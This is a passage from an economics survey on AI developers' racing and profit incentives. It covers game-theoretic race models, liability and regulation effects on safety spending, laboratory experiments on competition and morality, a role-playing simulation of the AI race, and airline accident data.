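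A year earlier, one of the three economists had come to a very different conclusion about the number of rivals. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer chooses how much freedom x to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology more useful, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the developer that allows the most freedom. If nothing goes wrong, developer i wins with probability

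xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α)

where N is the number of developers and α measures how much a technical advantage helps. A developer that is stricter than the most reckless one makes winning harder for itself without making anyone safer. Everyone therefore ends up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the developer that values winning most.

Polborn worked through a case in which the risk rises in proportion to x. The chance of catastrophe is then

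1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)]

where v is what the most reckless developer thinks winning is worth, as a multiple of its loss in a catastrophe. Suppose v is 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. If α is 3, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two developers, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If α is 30, the figures are 42%, 32% and 21%. A lone developer has nobody to beat and takes no such risk. These are the best outcomes that competition allows, because it is also stable for everyone to abandon all restrictions. No developer would then gain by being strict alone.

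Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite result because they make different assumptions about who causes the disaster. In their model, a team's shortcuts do harm only if that team wins. When nobody knows anyone's capability, each extra rival makes winning less likely, so a team has less to lose by taking them. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the others adds to the risk whether it wins or not. Extra rivals barely reduce that added risk, but they reduce the benefit of going further, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

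Which model fits AI better depends on the kind of catastrophe. If the danger is that the first very capable system escapes its developer's control, only the winner's precautions matter, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the danger is that some chatbot helps a terrorist make a weapon, the least careful developer matters most, even if it isn't in the lead.

Polborn's result also depends on the size of the prize. If winning is worth more than the loss from a catastrophe, going from two developers to three makes them more reckless. If it is worth three times that loss, the danger peaks with three developers and falls when a fourth joins. Because restraint requires no spending in Polborn's model, the model leaves out the division of resources that produces the result in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

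*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. If the industry's total hazard at a given level of research stays the same however many laboratories there are, each new one makes the others race harder. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, each may slow down, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

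### How much of the race is about winning

Gan also tried to separate the pull of the prize from developers' disregard for harm to others. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. Removing the prize first, while each laboratory still ignores harm to the others, closes more than 90% of the gap between 75% and 4.1%. The prize accounts for less of the gap if the disregard for harm is removed first, and for 65% on average across the two orders. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average is 44%.

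These percentages rest on assumptions, so they aren't evidence that real developers want to win. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would put half of their computing power into research. At that level of research, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and disregard for others justify accepting only 0.75 percentage points of hazard to save a month, so in the model the contest accounts for the rest. The calculation fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed amount of research.

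The prize in Gan's model is also commercial. A developer that wanted only money would pursue it as eagerly as one that wanted glory, so the model can't distinguish a desire to win from a desire for profit. It does show that racing depends on being able to get ahead. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could gain a lead, and in the model they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real open releases come months late and leave out some of the research, so they would slow the race much less.

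### When to deploy

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considered two developers, each deciding whether to deploy AGI or let the other do it. AGI is worth V if it works, which has probability q, and otherwise costs each of them D. The leader pays I to deploy it, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

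Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The catastrophe appears in the payoffs from both leading and following, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Leading is better than following if V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)q), but deploying AGI is better than nobody deploying it only if V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because developers there race to deploy AGI even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody did.

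Suppose I is 10, D is 100, q is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. The developers race once V passes 12.5, although AGI is worth deploying only above 37.5. If D, the damage from a catastrophe, rises to 1,000, the deployment threshold rises to 262.5 but the racing threshold stays at 12.5. Warnings of a worse catastrophe would therefore not slow anybody down, but sharing the prize would. With D back at 100, giving the follower a 40% share raises both thresholds to 62.5, so the suicide region between them disappears.

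The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if somebody will deploy AGI now whatever the other developer does. If waiting gave both developers time to make AGI safer, the follower would face a smaller risk than the leader, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan compares the payoffs at a single moment, so the model gives no date for deployment.

Motives matter more when developers disagree about who is careful. A developer that expects its own AGI to be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

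D(q_self − q_rival)

In the example, a developer that rates its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70% has a premium of 10. That covers the entire cost of deploying, so the developer would race for AGI of any positive value. The premium grows with the developer's fear of a catastrophe, so a safety mission can produce the same rush as a desire to win. To tell the two motives apart, an observer would have to see what the developer does when its rival is clearly just as careful. A developer that only wanted to prevent a catastrophe would lose the extra reason to hurry, while one that wanted to win would keep racing.

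An earlier version of the paper, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), considered how the race might change over time. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy AGI, the leader can ignore it and take time over safety. Once the rival gets close, the same monitoring sets off a sprint. Careful behaviour early in the race would then be a poor guide to how developers behave near the end.

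Competition can also make developers wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a firm can learn from its rivals' experiments, so it may hold back and let them take the risks. Too few firms then enter the market. A developer that releases its model late may therefore be cautious, or it may be saving money by letting others make the mistakes first.

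*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, presents an evolutionary model in which developers copy whichever strategy has earned others more, without needing to calculate any of this. Careless developers advance faster but risk a setback. If someone can win soon, the careless ones tend to come out ahead and others copy them. In longer races, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions. Carelessness can spread through an industry without anybody wanting it to, as in Alchian's account of competition.

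### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Critics object that this is wrong if AGI is dangerous enough. Suppose success is worth W to the winner, a catastrophe costs D and has probability p, and nothing changes if nobody builds AGI. A developer whose rival has stopped gains by going on alone only if

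p < W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is four times as bad as success is good, the cutoff is 20%. Above it, the developer would rather stop if its rival stops, but would still rather race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Everyone racing and everyone holding back are both stable outcomes, so an agreement to hold back could last without punishments if each side trusted the other to keep it.

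Despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reports a similar condition. As Tan summarises the result, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan replies that this describes a choice before the race begins, and that a developer already in a race has to assume that its rival will continue. But the two sides disagree about whether the rival would continue.

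*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing itself makes AGI more dangerous. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and tests for dangerous behaviour lose much of their value if competitive pressure keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. If so, developers who expect a race should put p higher, which makes an agreement to stop more attractive to them.

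In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) showed how the same race can change from one kind of game into another. Two firms earn profits that rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's, but developing further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm continues whatever the other does. When it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If both firms can see immediately when the other stops, they stop before the risk gets too high. For example, if another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% while its rival stood still, both will have stopped by the time the risk of disaster reaches 3% a month.

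This restraint can fail if information arrives late. Each firm would like the other to stop first, and if news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may continue until the disaster happens. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, which can discourage both from stopping immediately.

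The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model want only profit and can still race to disaster, so such a race doesn't prove that developers care about winning for its own sake. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. That preference fits both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, since players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a race. The two games differ in what a developer does after its rivals have verifiably stopped.

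### What would test these models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. Researchers could compare how long developers test their AI systems with how far ahead they were at the time. A clear pattern would show that rivalry affects safety, but a company that feared losing customers would behave the same way. A better test of the desire to win would use systems that a developer never sells, or contests that bring it no customers.

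If a new frontier developer arrived and the existing developers responded by moving staff and computing power from safety to speed, that would favor Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model over Polborn's. Polborn also predicts that developers end up with equally loose restrictions, so lasting differences in their restrictions would be evidence against the simple version of his model. However, he notes that developers who care much less about winning might hold back if advancing the technology cost money.

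Another test would be to observe how competitors respond when a developer credibly slows down. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they should slow down too. In Gan's main calculations, they only partly match the slowdown, and their response depends on how the prize is divided, so they need not slow down at all. If competitors sped up to take the developer's customers, that would be evidence against Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model but not necessarily against Gan's.

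Nobody has measured the quantities needed to turn these predictions into numbers. These include how much developers would mind a rival's success, how much a small technical lead improves the chance of winning, how much of the prize second place would bring, and how much a given amount of safety work slows a developer down. The predictions also depend on developers' private estimates of the risk, which may be higher or lower than the ones they give in public. The models assume that developers must trade safety against speed, but some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, and a developer that wanted only to win would do that work anyway.

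## Models in which profit is the motive

A developer that wanted only money would do that work too. How much further it would go depends on who suffers when its models fail and who pays to prevent the failures. Take a company that spends x million dollars a year on safety, which leaves an expected harm of 100/x million dollars. If the company bears a share s of that harm, through lost customers or damages, its total cost is lowest when

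x = 10√s

The company in this example would spend $10 million on safety if it bore all the harm, $5 million if it bore a quarter, and $1 million if it bore a hundredth. It wants profit just as much in each case, so assuming that developers want profit predicts very little about their safety spending without a rough estimate of s, the share of the harm they bear.

### Customers, courts and regulators

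In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave an early account of what keeps s above zero. Customers avoid products they think are unsafe, courts make companies pay for injuries, and regulators can fine them. All of these pressures are imperfect. Customers often can't judge how safe an AI system is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Developers in a hurry to release may then each spend less on safety than they would all prefer. Askell and colleagues thought companies could cooperate to avoid this, especially if they trusted each other and had little to gain by breaking an agreement.

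Liability can cover harm to strangers, which customers may never notice, if the victims can prove what caused their injuries and the company can pay.

The second condition fails for very large disasters. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people take too little care when they could cause more damage than they can pay for. Anthropic's shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares, which was about $2 trillion when the company listed. A disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would cost them no more than one that did $2 trillion. The same argument implies that a valuable company has more reason to be careful than a nearly bankrupt one, even if neither cares about the victims.

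### Competition among a developer's customers

Much of the demand for safety comes from companies that build products on a developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. The developer bears neither loss directly.

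The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency separately over a fee for access. Each agency can add safety training of its own, using data from its own business, before it decides how many bookings to sell. An agency's cost per booking is

a + b/x^β

where x is the amount of useful safety training behind its chatbot, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces it. If the developer has done little, each agency adds training until

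x = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here λ is the price of a unit of training data, and A measures how much profit an agency loses when its cost per booking rises.

Competition can both strengthen and weaken an agency's incentive to do safety training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes some bookings from the other agencies. The agencies as a group don't gain from those bookings, so each one does more safety training than it would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. But extra competitors leave each agency with fewer bookings, so reducing the cost per booking is worth less.

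The table shows both effects for β = 1 and moderately similar products. In it, 100 is the level that each of two competing agencies would choose.

| Competing agencies | Safety level each chooses | Level that maximises joint profit | Level that maximises profits plus consumers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Each of five competing agencies does about 50% more safety training than it would if they coordinated, but less than each of two competing agencies would do. Competition therefore raises safety spending compared with the same number of agencies acting together, but not compared with a market with fewer agencies. The last column includes what travellers gain from the bookings but excludes any harm from accidents that the agencies don't pay for.

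With five agencies, each one's safety level falls at first as their products become closer substitutes, then rises once the products are very close substitutes.

The developer's safety training makes the model more valuable to the agencies, but bargaining gives the developer only part of that gain in higher fees. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay a flat fee, and quadrupling the developer's training data only doubles the data's usefulness to them. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, the developer collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the whole industry. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates with the developer separately.

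The developer does more safety work when there are more agencies, because one round of training serves them all. With enough agencies, it does so much that they add none of their own. Total safety can therefore fall as the first few competing agencies arrive, then rise as more join them. Tsoy also found that the developer invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges for each unit of text. This prediction is unusually specific, and neither a desire to win nor a safety mission gives an obvious reason to expect it.

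Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and models accidents common enough for more training data to reduce them predictably. The race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, concerns a catastrophe that would hurt every firm. Tsoy's relatively hopeful results depend on somebody in the supply chain paying for accidents, so they don't apply to disasters whose victims are mostly outside it.

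The model also has only one developer. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several developers and concludes that competition would lower their fees but leave safety investment unchanged. The second conclusion seems doubtful, because a developer's safety training in the model pays off in proportion to the number of firms it serves. A developer that split the same customers with four rivals should therefore do less of it.

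### Moving liability and adding to it

A legislature might try to get developers to do more safety training by making them pay part of the accident costs that their customers now pay. In Tsoy's model, this does not change anyone's safety training, because the developer raises its fee to recover the money.

New liability does change behaviour, but it can either encourage or discourage safety training. It makes training more worthwhile by raising the cost of accidents that training could prevent, but it also raises the cost of accidents that no training could prevent, which shrinks the business and makes training less worthwhile. If new liability adds 25% to preventable accident costs and reduces an agency's bookings by 10%, the return on safety training rises by 12.5% (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125). If bookings fall by 30% instead, the return falls by 12.5%.

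Choi and colleagues concluded that making a developer liable for all the harm it causes can make it too cautious. Their model concerns the timing of a release and leaves out spending on safety. A developer can release a technology immediately, learn whether it is dangerous, and withdraw it if so. Or it can wait for one period and run an internal test, which gives no false alarms but may miss a danger.

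A safe technology earns the developer a profit B and gives consumers a surplus C, which is what the technology is worth to them beyond its price. A dangerous one does total harm D, of which the developer pays L. A monopolist chooses the same release date as society would if

(D − L)/L = C/B

Suppose the profit is 10, the consumer surplus 20, the liability 5 and the total harm 15. The harm that the developer doesn't pay for is 10, or twice its liability, and the consumer surplus is twice its profit, so the condition holds. In the simplest case, with a single period and no test, the developer would release the technology if the chance of danger was below two thirds, which is also the best threshold for society. If the developer had to pay all 15, it would release the technology only if the chance was below 40%, because it would pay for all the harm from a failure but receive only a third of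 the benefit of a success.

The opposite mistake is probably more likely with powerful AI. If the total harm were 60 and the liability still 5, society would want the developer to stop at a one-third chance of danger, but the developer would accept anything up to two thirds. The liability would have to rise to 20 to correct this. For a big enough disaster, the liability needed would be more than the company is worth, so no court could collect it.

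### When two developers can release

Even the right liability doesn't prevent a race between two developers. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the example in which the monopolist chose correctly, and each developer's technology has a 70% chance of being dangerous. An internal test would detect any danger. Releasing without the test loses 0.5 on average in the first period (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5), so the developers would earn more in total if both waited, which would also be better for society.

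But a developer that releases first keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half, if its rival enters later. It expects to gain

10 × (chance that both technologies are safe) × (k − ½)

If the technologies are always safe or dangerous together, the chance that both are safe is 30%. With k at 80%, a developer gains 0.9 by going first and loses only 0.5. Both developers therefore release immediately, and each is 0.25 worse off than if both had waited.

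If the two risks are independent, the chance that both technologies are safe is 9%, and the gain from going first falls to 0.27. That is enough to make a developer release only if its rival is releasing too, because the two then split the first-period loss and each expects to lose 0.25. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. But each would wait if it expected the other to wait. With fully linked risks and a k of 55%, the gain is 0.15 and both wait.

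The conditions for a race are therefore a large first-mover advantage, closely related technologies, and a test good enough to make waiting worthwhile. The first two are plausible for AI. Early users supply data that can improve the next model, and they may find it hard to switch to a competitor. Developers also build their models in similar ways, so a hidden flaw in one may well exist in another.

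When the test is poor, related technologies can have the opposite effect. Suppose the risks are fully linked, the chance of danger is 74%, the test detects 80% of dangers, and k is 55%. If one developer releases first, it expects to earn 0.33, while the other watches and expects to earn 1.17. If both wait, each expects to earn 0.63. Neither wants to release first, although together they would expect to earn 1.50 if one did and only 1.27 if both waited.

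This delay is longer than would maximize the developers' joint profit, but it may benefit society if the harm greatly exceeds the liability. Choi and colleagues find that when the two periods matter equally and the harm is large enough, society is best off if neither developer releases in the first period. Their model also assumes that withdrawing a dangerous technology stops the harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

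### When a safety standard backfires

Regulation can also reduce the safety spending of companies that care only about profit. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a particular use, such as healthcare. The developer invests in performance and safety first, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product or both.

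In one of their examples, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of what it contributes. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds. The developer can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.4 alone. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the specialist bears the full cost.

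In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A lower standard would cost the developer more revenue than it saved. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this general form, if both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation, some weak standard that applies only to the specialist will backfire. A standard that applies only to the developer never backfires.

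Safety standards that bind both companies can leave both better off. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.35 for the developer's model and 0.7 for the finished product, each company earns about 21% more from safety than without regulation. Each was holding back because it paid the full cost of its own contribution but received only half the revenue. Under the rule, each knows the other will do its part. A developer that campaigns for safety regulation may therefore be acting out of self-interest, even if the rule would bind it too.

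This backfiring doesn't happen in Tsoy's model. A standard below the safety level that the travel agencies already reach has no effect. The likely reason is when the companies negotiate. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after it has done its safety training, so if it did less, the agencies would have to make up the difference and would agree to pay less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies settle their shares of the revenue before either invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it leaves all the safety work to the specialist.

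Long-term revenue-sharing contracts resemble Laufer and colleagues' version. A developer that trains a model and then sets a price for access is closer to Tsoy's, although small customers pay the list price and don't bargain. The two versions also differ in the number of customers. Laufer and colleagues proved their results for a single specialist, so those results don't show whether competition between specialists would weaken the effect.

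### Why there are few developers

These models take the number of companies as given. Korinek and Vipra explained why so few companies develop frontier AI. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, and serving each additional user costs relatively little, so its average cost falls as it gains users. One general-purpose AI model can also serve many markets, so a company that has paid for the training can enter another market cheaply.

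Suppose developers together earn $60 billion after paying to run their models, and training a competitive model costs each of them $10 billion. The market can support six equal developers. If training costs triple while earnings double, it can support only four. Korinek and Vipra also expected the leader's own models to speed up its research, which would increase the advantage of being first. In Choi and colleagues' model, a larger first-mover advantage makes a race more likely, so if rising costs leave fewer developers, those that remain could still be more likely to race.

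The effect of concentration on safety spending is less clear. Larger developers have more sales to cover the fixed cost of safety research, but their customers have fewer alternatives, so a developer that neglects safety loses fewer of them.

Demands for safety can also make it easier for new companies to enter the market. In *Safety versus Performance* (2025), Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt considered an established company that has to give up some performance for safety because an unsafe model would damage its reputation. A newcomer attracts less scrutiny and can concentrate on performance, so it may need far less data than the established company to compete. They proved this for linear regression, a much simpler technique than the ones behind chatbots.

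The result from Jagadeesan and colleagues depends on customers and the press judging newcomers more leniently. A rule that cost every developer $50 million to comply with would instead favor established developers, because a small company has fewer sales to cover the cost. If they are right about the leniency, established developers should spend more on safety than newcomers even when all of them want only profit. A large developer's bigger safety team would then be weak evidence that it has any motive besides profit.

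The table shows which way each market condition should push a profit-seeking company. Choi and colleagues make predictions about release dates, which can change independently of safety budgets.

| Market condition | Predicted direction | Where the models disagree or the answer varies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay for more of the harm | More safety spending, later release | Spending falls in Tsoy's model if training could prevent few of the accidents |
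| Harm falls on people who neither buy nor can sue | Little safety spending | No disagreement |
| More firms compete using one developer's model | Each firm aims for less safety, and the developer spends more | Tsoy: the total can fall with few firms and rises with many |
| More developers compete | **Disputed** | Tsoy: lower fees, same safety. Choi and colleagues: release too early or too late. Dewatripont and Tirole: no change while prices can fall |
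| Being first is worth more | Earlier release | No disagreement, but only Choi and colleagues model it |
| Developers' technologies share more risks | Earlier release if tests are good, often later if they are poor | Depends on the quality of testing |
| Weak standard for customer firms only | **Disputed** | Laufer and colleagues: less safety. Tsoy: no change |
| Standard for the developer's model only | The same or more safety | Tsoy and Laufer and colleagues agree, unless the standard is so strict that the developer leaves |
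| Training costs leave fewer, larger developers | Unclear | More users to pay for research, but customers have fewer alternatives |
| Newcomers face less scrutiny | Established developers spend more than newcomers | A fixed compliance cost for everyone would make entry harder instead of easier |

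## Experiments on rivalry, and records of older industries

The models of racing and of profit-seeking both assume that people respond to competition in a particular way. The AI industry offers few chances to test this assumption, because it has had only a handful of frontier developers and a few years of history. Economists have created competition in laboratories, where they can decide at random who faces it. Other researchers have studied older industries with long records of how safely or carefully companies and scientists worked. The records involve much higher stakes than the experiments, but conditions such as an airline's profits were not assigned at random, so their effects are harder to isolate.

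### Markets and the life of a mouse

In the best-known experiment, *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters bought any that participants saved. Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse die. Others entered a market in which a buyer and a seller bargained for ten rounds over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they reached a deal.

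*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the 10 euros, while 72.2% of the 36 sellers in the two-person market accepted 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech also ran a market with more buyers and sellers, where the price of a life fell sharply, according to the abstract that Faunalytics (2015) reproduces. Choices with no moral element barely differed between the settings. In each setting, about a quarter of people held out. *Markets Tempt*, a personal web page, quotes Falk and Szech as finding that 22.2% of traders in the two-person market and 24.1% in the larger one never traded, and that 27.1% of people deciding alone refused even 50 euros.

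Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir noticed a flaw in Falk and Szech's comparison. The people deciding alone had made one decision, whereas the traders had played ten rounds, and the comparison used the lowest price each seller accepted in any round. The three economists therefore ran their own version, in which 404 students in Zurich chose between up to 20 Swiss francs and a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some students bargained in a market and others decided alone. In each setting, some did so once and others ten times.

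| Students who accepted 10 francs or less | No market | Market |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds, counting each student's lowest price | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Ten rounds, counting each student's median price | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Repetition made a significant difference, but the market did not once the number of rounds was the same. Of the 98 students who decided alone ten times, 57 changed their price at least once. Of those 57, 89.5% accepted 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42.1% did so in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice may have felt like permission to make a selfish one, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

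A frontier developer decides several times a year whether to release a model. If one careless release could cause a disaster, the developer's lowest standard matters more than its usual one. People who decide repeatedly may sometimes lower their standards even when they have no rivals, so a good record over several releases would only partly reassure us about the next. Students in a laboratory are at best a rough guide to how a developer would behave, since a company can have formal rules and require several people to approve a release.

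In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) argued that Falk and Szech's results support the opposite of their conclusion. In Breyer and Weimann's view, the trade that killed the mouse was between the participants and the experimenters, and the "buyer" and "seller" only bargained over how to divide the money. If so, the people who decided alone were also trading, and the experiment did not compare a market with the absence of one.

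### Buyers who pay to protect strangers

Falk and Szech's traders could not buy or sell a harmless alternative. In the laboratory market of Bartling, Weber and Yao's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), sellers could make a product cheaply, which harmed a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept avoiding the harmful version, and the responsible one sold at a higher price. People who cared only about their own earnings would have traded only the cheap product. An earlier version of the paper, Bartling and Weber's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2013), reported that the responsible behaviour generally persisted when sellers faced stronger competition and when buyers had limited information. A second study, in China, found significantly less responsible behaviour.

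These results complicate the profit models' prediction that a company will spend little on protecting strangers, because even a company that wants only money will do some of this if customers will pay for it. But this only works if customers connect the product with the harm. Participants in the experiment knew that a cheap product could hurt someone, but a bank choosing between two chatbots usually can't tell which is more likely to help a criminal.

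Customers also need enough money to buy responsibly. Bartling, Valero and Weber varied buyers' incomes in a similar experiment and found that higher incomes raised the share of responsible purchases. Shleifer argued that business owners also act more responsibly when their incomes are higher.

### One question, 45 experiments

A single experiment can mislead if its result depends on details of the design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs at the same time and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competitive version they earned an extra 70 pence for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed for a £10 bonus and then chose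 how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person facing competition would behave worse than one not facing it about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The effect varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of such experiments. The half of the designs that other teams rated as better showed no clear effect. In four designs, people dropped out at different rates depending on whether they faced competition, and excluding those four shrinks the average effect to 0.066.

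In 26 of the 45 designs, behaving badly helped people win, much as skipping tests might help a developer release first. These designs did not produce clearly worse behaviour than the other 19, but 45 designs are too few to detect a moderate difference.

This evidence only slightly weakens the race models. Developers in those models cut safety because competition gives them more to lose by being careful, not because they become less ethical, and a bonus of 70 pence adds little to that loss. The experiments count more against the idea that rivalry itself corrupts people, so a forecaster should put more weight on what a developer stands to lose by being careful.

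One of the 45 teams found a larger effect among people who had lost. In its account for Medical Xpress (2023), the losers of a number-guessing contest became more dishonest by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners did not change. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody had yet replicated it. If the pattern is real, developers that have fallen behind deserve the closest attention. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, their willingness to cut corners would make the leader less careful too.

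### Playing out the AI race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, a team decides where to put its AI research and takes up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's work, and it can keep these decisions secret. If a team builds AI powerful enough to transform society, a roll of the dice decides whether the system is safe.

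The company teams nearly always raced when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how much safety mattered, but those aiming for the most powerful AI put most of their research into capability. They turned to safety only near the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its system the chance to wait. No team delayed over safety concerns, although at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

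Agreements to slow down or build the technology together were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Teams rarely prioritized audits that could have exposed the cheating. Some games included a pause in development before the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better. Teams could therefore be cautious earlier in the game, but not when they were about to deploy. This pattern resembles the late sprint in Tan's model.

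The designers built some of this behaviour into the game by giving teams victory conditions and writing the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game and later co-wrote the paper, decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

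Players with no real stakes might be more reckless than executives or more careful. They might gamble more because a simulated catastrophe kills nobody and gambling may make a better story. They might also be more willing to wait, since they wouldn't lose salary, shares or customers by waiting, but no team waited.

Such games are better for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. In quite a few sessions, for example, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, which most formal race models leave out. The games can't show what motivates real developers, because the rules define what counts as winning.

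Organisers could test single-motive models by assigning motives at random. They would tell some company teams to maximise profit and others to prevent a disaster, keep the rest of the game the same, and pay players according to how well they met their goal. If both kinds of team deployed equally early, the structure of the race would explain the timing better than the motive would. Language models could play thousands of such games cheaply, but their choices would depend on how developers had trained them, so the results would be poor evidence of what executives want.

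### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines risk lives and their own survival when they neglect safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) from the year before, because an accident can itself reduce profits. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, flights to foreign airports, conditions in Alaska, each airline's experience and industry-wide safety trends.

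Less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly the small and midsize ones. Accidents were rare, averaging 1.35 per airline per year, and about one in eight was fatal. Rose therefore also examined incidents, dangerous events that end without serious injury or damage. In the early to mid-1980s there were about 87 incidents per million departures, compared with three accidents. Incidents showed the same pattern, but the data are less reliable because a careful airline may report more of them.

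The profit motive can explain this result if airlines have trouble raising money. A company that can't borrow may postpone maintenance that would have paid for itself, and the owners of a nearly bankrupt airline have little left to lose in a crash. But an airline that cared deeply about its passengers would also have to cut safety spending when its cash ran out. Rose's comparison therefore supports the view that finances limit safety spending, but it doesn't distinguish between motives. Poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

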